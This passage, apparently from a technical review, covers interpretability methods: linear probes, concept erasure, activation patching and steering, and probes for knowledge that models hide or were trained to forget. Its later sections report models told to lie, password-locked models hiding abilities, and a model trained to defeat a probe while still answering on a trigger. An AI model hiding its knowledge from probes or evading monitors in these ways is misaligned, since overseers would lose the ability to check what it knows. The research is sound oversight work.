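| Prince Harry | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 |

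The last two rows are both estimates of how many times the training text mentions Princess Diana, so they should match. But the estimate is 44 times lower when the question is about Prince Harry than when it is about Prince William. Someone who had used only the question about Prince Harry would have concluded that Diana was obscure in the training text.

The method also can't identify a term that the model never saw. Merullo and colleagues trained the random forest only on terms that appeared more than once. Its estimate is an average of counts from its training examples, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Even for a name missing from the model's training text, it would estimate that the name had appeared more than once.

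### Following concepts through training

Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Researchers can use these to check whether a concept becomes decodable at the same time as it starts to affect the model's behavior.

Wang and colleagues, whose selectivity scores for Pythia came up earlier, also measured how strongly the training objective acts on a concept. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe and took the set of directions it used. They then calculated the gradient of the model's prediction error, which shows how small changes in an activation would affect the error, and found the share π of its squared length that lay along those directions. For k directions in a space of d dimensions, random directions would have a share of k/d on average, so they defined

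engagement = log₂( π / (k/d) )

*Concept Energy* is the engagement for the real concept minus the engagement for a control task with random labels. For example, 15 random directions in 1,024 dimensions would have a share of about 1.5 per cent. If the concept's directions have 5.9 per cent, about four times the random share, the engagement is 2. If the control's directions have 2.9 per cent, about twice the random share, its engagement is 1. The Concept Energy is then 2 minus 1, which is 1.

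Wang and colleagues tracked 12 linguistic concepts in this way. In Pythia-410M, the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 concepts and at about the same time for the other. In Pythia-1B, the peak came first for 9. But the order depends on the choice of event. The point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated came before the steepest rise in decodability for only 4 concepts in each model.

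They compared what a probe could decode with how the model behaved on subject-verb agreement, as in "the keys are". In Pythia-410M, the probe's ability to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 297 of training, and Concept Energy peaked soon after, around step 357. The model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest much later, around step 1,414. The probe and the behavioural test used different sentences, which may account for some of the delay.

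Information can also remain decodable after it stops affecting a model's behaviour. Early in training, Pythia's predictions came to resemble the overall frequencies of tokens in English text, then moved away from them as the model learned to use context. A probe could still read token frequency from the activations long afterwards. Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy is not evidence that a model uses a concept either, because it measures how sensitive the prediction error is to certain directions without changing the activations.

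In *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the activations in checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters, after briefly training each one on dialogues. To find a direction for anger, they compared activations for pairs of short scenarios, such as someone pushing into a queue and someone finding a photograph of a lost relative, and took the direction along which the differences varied most. They added this direction to the activations while the model was writing, and ChatGPT rated how angry the text was.

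The anger direction looked like noise until almost halfway through training. Steering with it had no notable effect until about 68 per cent of the way through, after which it quickly became effective. Before then, the model could already express anger when prompted to. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and more weakly.

So a failed attempt at steering does not show that a model lacks a concept, and it may not even show that the model has no usable direction for it. She and colleagues used the same steering strength throughout, although they found that the best strength differed between models, and they did not try directions from trained probes. A different strength or a better direction might have worked earlier.

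*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tracks the region of activation space that a concept occupies. It describes the region as a *capsule*, a cone around the average direction of the concept's examples, cut off at the lengths of their shortest and longest activations. For each concept, the researchers fitted a capsule to 50 examples and tested it on 50 others. On average, 94 per cent of the new examples fell inside.

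The method almost guarantees that figure. A new example has about a 1 in 51 chance of being farther from the axis than all 50 fitted examples, the same chance of being shorter than all of them, and the same chance of being longer. Expected coverage is therefore about 1 − 3/51, or 94 per cent, even for 50 images chosen at random. A more useful measure is the share of examples inside the capsule that have the concept, when the test has equal numbers of examples with and without it. This share was only 50 to 55 per cent for objects in pictures, where 50 means no separation, and 79 per cent for groups of related words in a language model.

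Tang and colleagues used capsules to track an image model, CLIP, through training. The capsules became much narrower in the last block of layers and widened in earlier blocks. These changes were similar across concepts, so they show more about how training reorganised the whole space than about what the model learned of any one concept. When the researchers trained a language model further on mathematics problems, most capsules hardly moved, but the one for "minute" narrowed at a late layer. The model's accuracy rose from 51.2 to 53.6 per cent, but the researchers did not test whether the narrower capsule contributed to the gain.

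*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that Pythia's representations kept changing after its accuracy stopped improving. Some features that first detected particular tokens later responded to abstract groups, such as nouns formed from verbs.

These studies show no fixed order in which decodability, geometry and function appear, so a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of another. In Pythia, number agreement was decodable well before the model's behaviour improved. CrystalCoder expressed anger before anyone could steer it along a linear direction. In OLMo-7B, linear structure and accuracy ended up within 11 percentage points of each other on average, though the constellations were an exception.

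### Why there is no general detection threshold

Filters might have missed 24 million tokens in Beam's training text, enough to fill 24,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. The evidence does not support the inference that a concept with no linear structure must have appeared in far fewer documents than that. An auditor could draw that inference if a threshold of about 1,000 mentions applied to any concept.

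One problem is the spread around the trend, which makes predicted counts imprecise. Suppose the correlation of 0.82 applies to the logarithm of the count, and counts vary between relations with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 30 either way. The error in predicting a count from causality then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(1 − 0.82²), or 0.86 powers of ten. A 95 per cent interval extends by a factor of almost 50 in each direction, so an estimate of 1,000 mentions would be compatible with anything from about 20 to 50,000.

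The thresholds also apply to averages over whole relations, so they are weak evidence about any single fact, such as one country's capital. Rohweder and colleagues found that their predictor, which worked well across relations, had a median correlation of only 0.24 with the formula's performance on individual facts within a relation. For some relations the correlation was negative.

Some of the differences between relations come from the scoring. Both faithfulness and causality count only the first token of the answer. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B's answer to where someone studied began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a formula could agree with the model without identifying the right university. For the years in which presidents were born or elected, faithfulness was at first 100 per cent because the first token was always a space. It fell to 74 and 79 per cent after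 the researchers corrected this. The number of possible answers also matters, because a formula needs much less information to choose between two genders than to name a person's mother.

The threshold also depends on the model. OLMo-1B needed about four times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B. Merullo and colleagues had only three models, so they could not establish how the threshold changes with size. An auditor would be extrapolating from models with at most 7 billion parameters to ones that may be a hundred times larger.

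They also did not test concepts that were missing from the training text. Even the rare constellation facts had appeared about 21 times each on average. A relationship found between 20 and several thousand mentions does not establish what a model's activations look like after two mentions, or none.

For a category such as toxicity, it isn't clear what to count. Merullo and colleagues ran into this problem when they extended their analysis to eight commonsense relations, where the correlation fell to 0.42. One of these relations pairs "researching history" with "historian", but a model can learn what a historian is from many passages that contain neither phrase. Toxicity has no subject and object, and much abusive writing contains no word that a search could look for.

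## Interventions that test whether a model uses a concept

Ravichander and colleagues found that a model can represent a concept it doesn't need, so researchers test whether a model uses a concept by editing its activations. They run the model up to some layer, change the activations there, run the remaining layers on the new values, and compare the model's behaviour with and without the edit. The edit may remove the concept, strengthen it, or replace an activation with one from another input.

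### Removing a concept

To remove a concept direction, researchers scale it to length 1, which gives a vector u, and subtract the part of each activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

In the earlier two-dimensional example, toxic texts averaged (5, 3) and harmless texts (1, 1), a difference of (4, 2). Removing that direction moves both averages to the same point, (−0.2, 0.4). In their paper on a removal method called LEACE, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that if the two averages are equal, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, and if they differ, some linear probe can.

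The best direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one to remove. The more accurate probe in the example above had the direction (1, 2), but removing this direction works less well because it leaves the averages some way apart, at (2.8, −1.4) and (0.4, −0.2). If the activations follow a normal distribution with the variances given earlier, a newly trained probe would still classify about 77 per cent of texts correctly, compared with 92 per cent before the removal.

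LEACE makes the class means equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [ w · (h − m) / (w · d) ] d

where d is the difference of means, m the average activation, and w the direction of the linear discriminant probe. The probe's direction determines how far to move each activation, and the difference of means determines which way. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, both class means move to (3, 2), and the text at (4, 1) moves to (4.5, 1.25).

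Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced removal as a test of whether a model uses what a probe finds. They used an older method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, removes the directions it relies on, and repeats both steps on what is left until a classifier scores within one point of always guessing the most common label. They removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word, which it had done 94 per cent of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

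| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation (41 labels) | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

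A probe could detect the start of a phrase well above the baseline, but removing this information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Part of speech was also easy to decode, and removing it lowered the model's accuracy by 32 points. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal, although six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

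The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations. Elazar and colleagues had a second control for such cases, in which they gave the model the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained the part that came after the edit. For parts of speech, this restored accuracy completely, which suggests that the missing labels explained the damage. For grammatical relations, it restored accuracy to only 74 per cent, so the removal had destroyed other information too.

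Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests. In two of them, INLP did less damage than removing the same number of random directions, so it gave no evidence that BERT used the property. LEACE needed to remove far fewer directions and did more damage than its random control in all three. But removing the 12 part-of-speech tags with LEACE lowered BERT's score by only 4 points, compared with 21 for INLP in the repeated test. BERT seems to use part of speech at its last layer, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the removal method.

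### Swapping activations

Swapping activations, usually called *activation patching*, does not require a concept direction. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and check whether the second run's output moves towards the first's.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used swaps to study a vision transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles. Such a model splits an image into patches, treats each as a token, and reads its final answer from a separate summary token. In one test, Huang and Chang copied object A's activation from an image containing objects A and B into an image containing only A. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though B was still missing. A's activation must therefore have held some information about the rest of the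 two-object image.

Linear probes found little of this information. They predicted the number of objects from object tokens with more than 90 per cent accuracy only in the final layers, where swapping those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the summary token also passed 90 per cent in the middle layers, but swapping that token affected the answer only in the final layers.

The probes may have done poorly in the middle layers partly because they had too little training data. Huang and Chang trained them on one token of each kind from 750 images, and each activation has 768 numbers. But the information about the count also seems to have been imprecise. Copying the shared object's activation from an image with three objects into an image with one raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

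Object tokens stop mattering because the model takes its answer from the summary token. After the tokens exchange information for the last time, nothing in an object token can reach the output. A tester who swapped only object tokens in the final layers would find that the count was easy to decode from them but had no effect on the output, even though the model's only task is counting.

### Steering, and a common scale

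*Steering*, which Li and colleagues used to make models write less toxic text, adds a multiple of a concept direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αu

The strength α is a free choice, so the edited activation may lie far from any the model would compute by itself.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put removal, swapping and steering on a single scale. They use pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, and describe an edited activation by a number λ:

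edited value = midpoint of the pair + λ × half the difference between them

At λ = 1, the input is unedited. At 0 the edit removes the difference, at −1 it substitutes the partner's value, and below −1 it moves the input past that value. In the two-dimensional example, the average toxic text starts at (5, 3) and moves to (3, 2) at λ = 0, (1, 1) at λ = −1, and (−3, −1) at λ = −3, where it is far from both classes.

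Plain projection, the first formula in this section, makes every text score as less toxic than a typical harmless one. On the direction (4, 2), toxic texts average a score of 26 and harmless texts a score of 6. Projection sets every score to 0, which is λ = −1.6 for the average toxic text. Any change in behaviour may therefore come from this overshoot. LEACE avoids the overshoot by moving the class means to the average activation.

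### Splitting a probe into features

Even if removing a probe's whole direction changes a model's behaviour, the model may be using only part of that direction. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to identify that part in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied a probe that separated true factual statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, while the model judged the statements under an instruction to answer wrongly.

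They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ that is usually zero. The probe's score is then approximately

w · h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

A set of 16,384 features was ranked in two ways: by how closely each feature aligns with the probe (the size of w · dᵢ), and by how strongly a small change in it would affect the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would give fewer than one.

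Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's score than the shared features did. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, with the shared features changing 12.2 per cent of answers and the probe-only features changing 8.5 per cent.

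Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18 per cent of answers, so the direction as a whole affects the output. It is less clear that removing it changed how the model judges truth. In one test on 800 statements, Gemma answered "True" 710 times before any edit, and 86 of the 90 changes were from "True" to "False". The test may mainly have measured how easily the edit could overcome a general tendency to say "True".

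Choosing features by their alignment with the probe worked poorly because alignment doesn't measure whether a feature is ever active. When the researchers instead chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score, removing them changed 17.6 per cent of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. A tester who removes only the features closest to the probe's direction could therefore miss most of that direction's effect.

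### Why a test can miss a concept that the model uses

Removing a direction may leave the concept in place. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), deleting a probe's direction reduced a model's accuracy on a bracket-matching task by nearly a third, yet a newly trained probe was as accurate as the original. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a true-or-false label was still fully decodable after the researchers removed one direction. If behaviour does not change after such an edit, the model may be using what remains of the concept.

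A soft filter shrinks activations along certain directions without setting them to zero, so it cannot remove the information they carry. If it shrinks a coordinate to a tenth of its size, a new probe can compensate with a weight ten times as large. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) compared a soft filter with erasure for seven traits, such as flattery and humour, in three models. New probes averaged 89.3 per cent accuracy both before and after the filter, compared with 66.3 per cent after LEACE and 66.9 per cent after removing 20 directions with INLP.

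Guessing would give 50 per cent, so LEACE also left some information about the trait. LEACE is proven to defeat linear probes only on the data used to calculate the edit. Razdan and Balamurugan calculated each edit from 120 examples and tested it on others, whose class means would have been slightly different. They did not measure the models' behaviour after erasure, so their results show which edits hide a trait from a linear probe, but not whether the models needed it.

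A model can also rebuild what an edit removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied the erasure method LEACE at every layer, calculating each edit with the earlier ones in place. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An earlier erasure method raised it to 3.24, probably because it damaged more unrelated information.

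*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports an experiment on Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Removing one concept direction during the second pass changed none of the previously correct answers, because later passes reconstructed the concept. A wider removal that prevented the reconstruction did have an effect.

When a component is removed, others can make up for the loss without rebuilding the concept. Ahmad and colleagues studied how four chat models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. Of the 81 later components they tested that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, 52 worked against those neurons. Suppose one of these neurons adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and an opposing component that responds to it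 subtracts 4. Removing the neuron also removes the opposition, so the score falls by only 6 and the test understates the neuron's contribution.

Some backup components do nothing until the main ones fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) points out that tests on the intact model may not distinguish these backups from irrelevant components. It proposes removing the main components first and then measuring how much more each remaining one matters. If a model has several redundant representations of a concept, removing any one might have no effect.

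### Why a test can find a misleading effect

An edit aimed at one concept can damage another. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that probes gave weight to other features even in a set-up designed to make them learn only the concept. Removing the direction such a probe learns partly removes those features too.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both this damage and incomplete editing. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The edits targeted whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and were supposed to leave information about "keys" alone. Separate probes, trained on other data, checked the edited activations. *Completeness* C measures how fully the edit changed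 the target, and *selectivity* S how well it preserved the other noun. Their harmonic mean is the *reliability* R:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

The table gives the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
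| AlterRep | Changes singular to plural, or the reverse | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Does the same with a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes each activation to the opposite side of their decision boundaries. At most settings, this reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb from 98.6 per cent to nearly zero. No method was reliable at every layer, and non-linear edits did better than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9.

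Canby and colleagues conclude that removal may be a poor way to test for use. They acknowledge that part of the gap may come from their measure. Every English subject is singular or plural, so the checking probes never saw anything like an activation with grammatical number removed. Toxicity is easier to test because neutral text exists. Even so, an auditor who can write matched toxic and harmless versions of a text should probably try changing one into the other as well as removing the difference.

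An edit can also produce activations that the model never computes on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one of these activations with the second coordinate of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers' output. But the new activation may trigger a normally inactive part of the network, which may then produce the behaviour the tester expected.

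Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found very large departures from the normal range. They gave models prompts with worked examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish, and averaged the outputs of selected attention heads to get a steering vector. They then added the vector to the models' activations on prompts with the examples' answers shuffled. For comparison, they replaced the last token's activations at the chosen layer and every later one with those from the correctly ordered prompt. Steering had 54 per cent of the effect of this replacement in a Qwen model and 82 per cent in a Llama model.

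But the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations. When scaled to that typical length, they produced less than 2 per cent of the effect. In Qwen, an equally long vector for a different task worked at least as well as the vector for the correct task. The steering changed the answers without recreating the model's normal activation for the task.

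In the same experiment, replacing the activation at only one layer with the one from the correctly ordered prompt had almost no effect in either model. Replacing it at that layer and all later ones produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts. A tester who had tried only a single layer would have missed that this information mattered.

Shih and colleagues also ran a more convincing test, in which they trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a yes-or-no value that depended on the order of the moves. They reversed this value in the activation and left the written text unchanged. The next state the model wrote matched the result of applying the next move to the edited value 80 per cent of the time in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another. The same kind of edit along random directions produced a match about 2 per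 cent of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly, which is hard to explain unless the model was computing with the edited value.

Most concepts have no such exact rule, but a tester can at least check that edited activations stay within the normal range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared edited activations with natural ones. The edits changed the activations' lengths by no more than about 10 per cent, roughly the natural variation between inputs. Similar edits one token later moved the activations about as far from normal but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the results.

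### What follows from an effect, or from no effect

If an edit along a concept direction changes a model's behaviour on a task, and equally large random edits do not, the representation that the edit changed matters for that task, but it may not represent the concept. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) points out that the damage from removing an attention head does not show what information the head carried. Klein's toxicity probes partly followed mentions of particular groups. Removing such a direction from a filtered model might change what it writes about those groups, even if the model had never learned the concept of toxicity.

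A lack of effect is weaker evidence still. In BERT, removing information about where phrases start from the last layer did not reduce accuracy when the model could see the word it had to predict. But when Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing the same information from layers 5 and 7 did reduce accuracy. Likewise, testing how well a model chooses the next word of a news report would not show whether it uses toxicity to decide what to refuse.

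If removing a concept doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may lack the concept or may have it without using it. The result can't distinguish these cases, however carefully the tester carries out the edit. It can support the narrower claim that the model does not use the concept on a particular task. To support that claim, a new probe should fail to find the concept after the removal, at the edited layer and at later ones. The same procedure should also change the model's behaviour when applied to a concept the model is known to use. Finally, the tester should remove likely backup representations together with the main one, since each may hide the effect of losing the other.

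## Reading knowledge that a model withholds or was trained to forget

The edits in the last section change a model's activations for a single run but not its weights. Unlearning is further training that changes the weights and is meant to remove some knowledge permanently. Unlearned models are a hard test for probes because their answers can look like those of a model that never had the knowledge. A model told to hide an answer, by contrast, certainly has the knowledge. A useful probe should find the knowledge in models that are hiding it and, if unlearning works, not in unlearned models.

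### Two ways to make a model forget

Ideally, unlearning produces a model that behaves as if developers had retrained it from scratch without the unwanted text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that retraining usually costs too much, so developers adjust the finished model instead. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. But the steps stay just as large after the model has stopped producing that text, and the model soon writes gibberish.

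*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) makes the push fade. Its loss for each unwanted answer is

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where r is the probability the model now gives the answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a constant. The push on the answer is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times as strong as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start and about 0.02 once the answer has become 100 times less likely. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 invented authors. It gave reasonable results even when they tried to make a model forget half of the authors, whereas earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

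NPO lowers the probability of particular wordings of a fact, but the fact can survive in other wordings. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested unlearned models on the same facts in paraphrases that the unlearning had not used. In this test, 77 to 87 per cent of the models produced by NPO and similar methods still retained the facts.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on activations. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes it, RMU pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a random direction and holds those for other text in place. At a chosen layer, it minimises

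E‖h′(x) − cu‖² + α E‖h′(y) − h(y)‖²

where x is unwanted text, y is text the model should still handle well, h is the original model's activation and h′ the new one. The vector u is random and has length 1, c sets how far to push, and α sets how much weight to give to preserving the rest.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU along with a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. In the paper's first version, the method was called CUT and calculated its target direction from prompts about novices and experts. CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.5 points. The researchers then trained linear probes to pick the right answer from the unlearned models'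 activations, using half of the questions for training and the rest for testing. At every layer the probes did only slightly better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that CUT does more than hide the knowledge.

### The right answer among decoys

Dingeto designed a probe to distinguish a model that is hiding knowledge from one that has forgotten it. The probe adapts an idea from the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto's *Probe of Internal Recognition* gives a model a question with several options and reads the activation at the last token of each option.

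The probe's direction comes from a set K of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything:

w = (1/|K|) Σ_{q in K} ( x_{q,c} − average of x_{q,j} over the decoys j )

Here x_{q,c} is the activation for the right option of question q, and x_{q,j} is the activation for a decoy. Subtracting the decoy activations removes whatever all the options share, such as the subject of the question. For a new question, the probe scores each option as x_j · w and picks the one with the highest score.

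Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. In one known question, the right option's activation is (4, 2) and the decoys' average is (1, 1), a difference of (3, 1). In another, the difference is (1, 3), so w, the average of the two differences, is (2, 2). A new question has options with activations (3, 1), (1, 2), (0, 1) and (2, 1). Their scores, which are their dot products with w, are 8, 6, 2 and 6, so the probe picks the first option.

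Dingeto calls the method "reference-free" because it needs no separate honest model for comparison, though it does need the correct answers to a few questions. In Gemma-2-9B, a direction found from ten such questions recognised 82 per cent of hidden answers, and using 160 was no better. The choice of layer matters more, since recognition in the same model was near its baseline in the early layers, reached 0.85 about halfway through, and then fell near the output.

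That baseline is the probe's accuracy on questions classed as unknown to the model. A question counted as known only if the model answered it correctly under every rotation of the options. The baseline can exceed the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, probably because the model has some knowledge of many questions that fail this strict test. It therefore represents weak or unreliable knowledge rather than no exposure to the subject.

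When Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew, the probe picked the right option for 70% to 87% of the questions, compared with baselines of 28% to 40%. The probe also worked on models that other researchers had trained to hide their abilities. Recognition was 93% for a model that answered properly only when given a password, and 90% for a model treated with circuit breaking, a safety method that disrupts the processing behind unwanted outputs.

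This kind of test has only two options, so the right answer is always the one a lying model didn't give, and a probe can succeed by identifying the false answer and choosing the other one. Dingeto built such a probe, which scored 0.985 but fell to chance when trained on honest answers and tested on lies. The decoy method passed the same test. The wording of the options doesn't explain the results either. On a model trained to hide its answers, a classifier given only the text scored 0.30, while the probe scored 0.82.

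The evidence is weaker without a list of options. For open questions, Dingeto collected candidate answers from the model's own attempts. On a model trained to hide its answers, the probe scored 0.74, but the classifier that saw only the text scored 0.68. The method also requires candidates to compare, so it suits stored facts better than categories such as toxicity.

### Does the model use the recognition direction?

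To test this, Dingeto added a multiple of w to the activations at the tokens of a wrong option and checked whether the model then chose that option. Gemma-2-9B did so in 18.9 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent for matched random directions. Adding the direction that makes the model output the option's letter had no effect at those tokens, so w did not work simply by making the model output that letter. In another model, phi-4, steering with w succeeded in 12.2 per cent of cases.

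By the definition used earlier, the models use the representation that w changes. But steering failed in at least four out of five cases, and removing the direction from Gemma to show that the model needs it gave inconclusive results. The model may recognise the right answer in several ways, with the probe tracking only one of them.

### Recognition after unlearning

The same probe found much less after unlearning. The table shows recognition on questions from the unlearned subjects.

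| Model | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 |

The baseline for unknown questions was 0.35 for both Gemma and Qwen, so recognition in these models fell almost to the level of questions they had never known well. For Gemma, a stricter analysis that chose the layer without using the test questions gave 0.300 after RMU, against a baseline of 0.339. A positive control in that analysis scored 0.751, which suggests that the probe could still have detected recognition. The gap was also within a small margin of zero in an equivalence test. The main estimates are less precise. If they are independent, their confidence intervals are consistent with recognition anywhere from 0.06 below the baseline to 0.14 above it.

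Despite this fall, the facts may still be in the weights. RMU trains the model to replace its normal activations for the unwanted subject, and the probe reads those activations, so a low score confirms that RMU changed them as intended. RMU also disturbed activations for other subjects. When Dingeto applied it to cybersecurity alone, recognition fell from 0.91 to 0.68 for biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 for chemistry. Gemma presumably had not forgotten that much biology, so disturbed activations may also explain some of the fall for cybersecurity.

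Dingeto acknowledges that the method can't tell erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, because the probe finds nothing in either case. The method also can't distinguish either case from one where the model retains the knowledge in a form the probe doesn't read. A model trained against a particular probe can learn to defeat it. In Dingeto's tests, one model did so and could still answer when given a trigger.

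### A decoder on every layer

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much less favourable conclusion about unlearning. It begins with a theorem about a model's last step, which turns the final activation into a score for every token, then turns those scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities.

Suppose the final activation has two numbers, a and s, and the only possible outputs are the years 2004, 2005 and 2006. Their scores are a + 2s, 2s and −a + 2s. Raising s by 1 adds 2 to every score, so the probabilities don't change. The model could therefore store the right answer in s without affecting its output, and a probe could read it there.

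The theorem describes such a direction v in general. It writes the activation as

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

where r₀ is the average activation, S the sensitive fact, μ_S the average position along v for that fact, ζ random variation along v with variance τ², and ξ everything at right angles to v. Under the theorem's assumptions about this noise, the activation's information about the fact is at least

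I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

and the output's information is at most

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

Here Z is the output token, C is the preceding text, and N(μ_S) measures how widely the positions for different facts are spread. ε is the most that a step of length 1 along v changes any token's score, ignoring any shift common to all tokens. In the example with the years, ε is zero for the direction of s, so the output reveals nothing, however much information the activation contains.

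The bounds are less comparable than they look because the information in the activation is measured for someone who hasn't seen the question, and the information in the output for someone who has. If a question has only one right answer, seeing the question determines S, so the output adds no information even when the model answers correctly. The example with the years doesn't depend on this difference, and it shows that an output can carry no information about S while S can still be read from the activation. It doesn't show how often unlearning produces that state.

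Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore tested unlearned models. At each layer, they trained a decoder to generate text directly from the activations. Its weights started as a copy of those in the model's output layer. They trained the decoder on 80 per cent of the questions and answers that the model was supposed to have forgotten, and tested it on the other 20 per cent.

Across invented biographies, news articles and the WMDP biology questions, decoders on several layers recovered substantially more knowledge than most of the unlearned models revealed in their outputs. For example, one news question asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder on layer 28, three layers before the last, gave the correct answer, 2005. The decoders recovered more from models unlearned with RMU than from those unlearned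 with NPO, even though RMU had done well on the biology questions in multiple-choice form.

In the biographies, though, the models hadn't forgotten much. A measure of how often a model's answer implied the true one fell only from 26.7 to 18.6 after NPO and to 17.4 after RMU. The leakage expected within 64 sampled answers was 84.3 for the original model, 75.9 after NPO and 96.7 after RMU. The decoder's success is therefore unsurprising, since the models still produced the facts when sampled often enough.

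### Why the probes disagree

The results conflict most for Zephyr-7B on biology. Linear probes found almost no knowledge after CUT, the early version of RMU, while the decoders recovered a good deal after RMU. Dingeto's probe gave a result in between, scoring 0.46 after RMU. Its confidence interval, 0.39 to 0.52, is mostly above the baselines of 0.28 to 0.40 for the eight models in the hiding test. So even the results more favourable to unlearning don't show that Zephyr's knowledge disappeared completely.

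Reisizadeh and colleagues describe the decoder as a linear layer, like the model's own output layer, so non-linearity does not explain its success. But it generates an answer one token at a time instead of choosing among four options, and it can use the tokens it has already produced to predict the next. A model may fail to connect a question with the correct option's letter and still have activations that help to produce the answer in words.

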